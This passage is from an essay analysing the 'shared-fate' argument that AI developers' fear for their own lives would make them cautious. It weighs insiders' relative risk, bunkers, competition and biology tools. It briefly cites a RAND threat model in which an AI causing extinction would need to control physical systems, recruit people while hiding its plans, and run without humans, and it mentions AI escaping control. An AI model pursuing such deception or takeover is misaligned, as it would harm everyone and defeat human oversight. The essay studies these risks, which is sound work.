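An insider's job would probably matter more to their survival than their fortune. An engineer who could shut down a hostile system's servers would be an obvious threat to it, while a retired investor might be no threat. Suppose a faction kills 10% of the people with that kind of access and 1% of the population dies in the disorder that follows. The relative risk of death for people with access would be about 10, far outside the historical range, but for members of the faction it might be close to zero.

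### The shared-fate argument

The shared-fate argument has three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would probably kill the insiders.
2. The insiders believe this.
3. The belief leads them to take enough care to prevent it.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues similarly that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that superhuman AI threatens people. If fear for oneself is such a strong motive, it should also discourage people from building superhuman AI, but several companies are trying to. Perhaps their leaders do not think they are in danger, or think the rewards justify the risk, or expect somebody else to build it anyway. Salib does not treat his argument as a reason to do without careful regulation.

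The first premise is poorly supported for most non-extinction catastrophes. Among the past events with usable figures, only the persecution of Amsterdam's Jews killed more than half of the wealthiest or highest-ranking group. This is partly because few of the events killed half of the whole population. But in the earlier model, in which the rich face half as many exposures as everyone else, an insider would be more likely to die than to survive only if more than 75% of other people died.

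The premise that insiders would die too is much more plausible for a hostile AI, and true by definition for extinction. Supporters can also weaken it, because their argument only requires insiders to see a risk of death large enough to make them careful.

### How much insiders have at stake

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 60% of the population but only 15% of insiders. Insiders who thought only about their own lives would have a quarter as much to lose as everyone else. But 15% is still a frightening risk, almost as high as the 17% that British officers faced in the First World War.

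The relative difference is smaller for people who also care about their families. If the risks are independent, an insider's household of four has a 48% chance of losing at least one member, compared with 97% for other households of that size. By this measure, an insider's risk is about half that of other people, rather than a quarter.

These risks apply only if the catastrophe happens. If its chance is 10%, the low end of Amodei's estimate, the insider's risk of dying in it is 1.5%, compared with 6% for someone without protection. A safety measure that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% would lower the insider's risk by 0.15 percentage points and the unprotected person's by 0.6.

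Now suppose the safety measure requires a delay that would cost an executive $3 million, and the executive would pay $10 million to avoid each percentage point of risk to their own life. Without protection, the delay is worth $6 million to the executive, who accepts it. With protection, it is worth $1.5 million, so a purely selfish executive would release the product on time.

### Why belief matters even when it is false

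A useless shelter could weaken an insider's motive for caution as much as a good one, because the executive has to decide whether to delay the product's release before anyone knows whether the shelter works. If they wrongly believe that a bunker cuts their risk from 60% to 15%, they will refuse the delay just as they would if it really did.

Mistaken pessimism would have the opposite effect. If Altman is wrong to think his emergency supplies would be useless against AGI, the first premise is false in his case, but his belief still gives him a selfish reason to be careful.

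Insiders may also feel safe because they do not expect a catastrophe. Someone who sees no danger has no selfish reason to prevent it, with or without a bunker. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". In 2018 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone "overhyped". Both men may have changed their views since.

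People who see the danger may still accept it. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) suggests that many people would deploy an AI system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping. By contrast, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, which any sane passenger would refuse because it carries a 1% chance of killing them and two close family members.

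The two examples are compatible because the rewards are so different. Refusing the taxi driver's offer shows only that the passenger values the three lives at more than 500 minutes, since 1% of 500 minutes is five, and not what the passenger would do for a billion dollars. The person who takes the larger gamble also risks other people's lives. If the escaped system killed everyone, a 1% chance would amount to about 80 million expected deaths. Even an insider with no protection would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, because the insider's own life would be only one of those at risk.

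Competition weakens the third premise further. Suppose five companies each contribute two percentage points of a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one of them stops, its executives give up their profits but still face an 8% chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risks.

Past behaviour offers some evidence both for and against the idea that fear of dying makes AI leaders cautious. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling Altman and Musk, before they co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against pushing to build ever larger AI systems. All three went ahead. However, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks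 of their most capable models. Those plans show some caution, but companies also worry about customers, courts and regulators, so we cannot tell how much of that caution comes from fear of dying.

Many of the people whose choices matter in a pandemic might not be rich. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology from 76 countries and studied 57 in detail. They rated 13 as a high priority for reducing risk, and anyone could download and modify many of the most dangerous tools for free. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant held the developers of specialised models primarily responsible for this kind of risk.

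Most researchers who publish such tools presumably do not own bunkers, so they would face about the same danger as other professionals. They published the tools anyway, perhaps because they expected great medical benefits and thought misuse unlikely. This is evidence that sharing the danger does not by itself make developers cautious enough.

### Could insiders tell the difference in advance?

Supporters of the shared-fate argument can reply that nobody knows beforehand whether an AI catastrophe would leave survivors. An insider might expect to survive a pandemic or a famine, but a decision that risks one of these could also lead to extinction, which no bunker would prevent. The table adds the possibility of extinction to the earlier example, in which a survivable catastrophe kills 15% of insiders and 60% of everyone else.

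| Chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction | Insider's risk of death | Everyone else's risk | Insider's relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 24% | 64% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 58% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 0.95 |

The reply is therefore stronger the larger the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks extinction would be very hard to cause. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says his team looked at how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change to kill everyone. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. A combination of diseases might kill almost everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

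Vermeer's team also concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and be able to keep running without humans. None of the scenarios they studied could happen by accident. If they are right, most AI catastrophes would belong near the top of the table, where insiders' protection matters a lot.

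Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that people who lost control of an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI would not need to hurry. People who survived a first disaster could die in a later one, so a year in a bunker might only postpone death. This objection applies to a hostile AI that has taken control, but not to a pandemic that a group of people caused with an AI's help.

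Insiders can sometimes tell these dangers apart before they act. When a company is deciding whether to release a model that helps with biology, its leaders know that the main worry is misuse by people, and they might reasonably expect to be safer than most if the worst happened. The reply does little to restore their selfish motive for caution here. It is much stronger when a company is deciding whether to train an AI that could act for months without supervision, because its leaders cannot know whether a failure would cause an expensive accident or produce an AI that nobody could stop.
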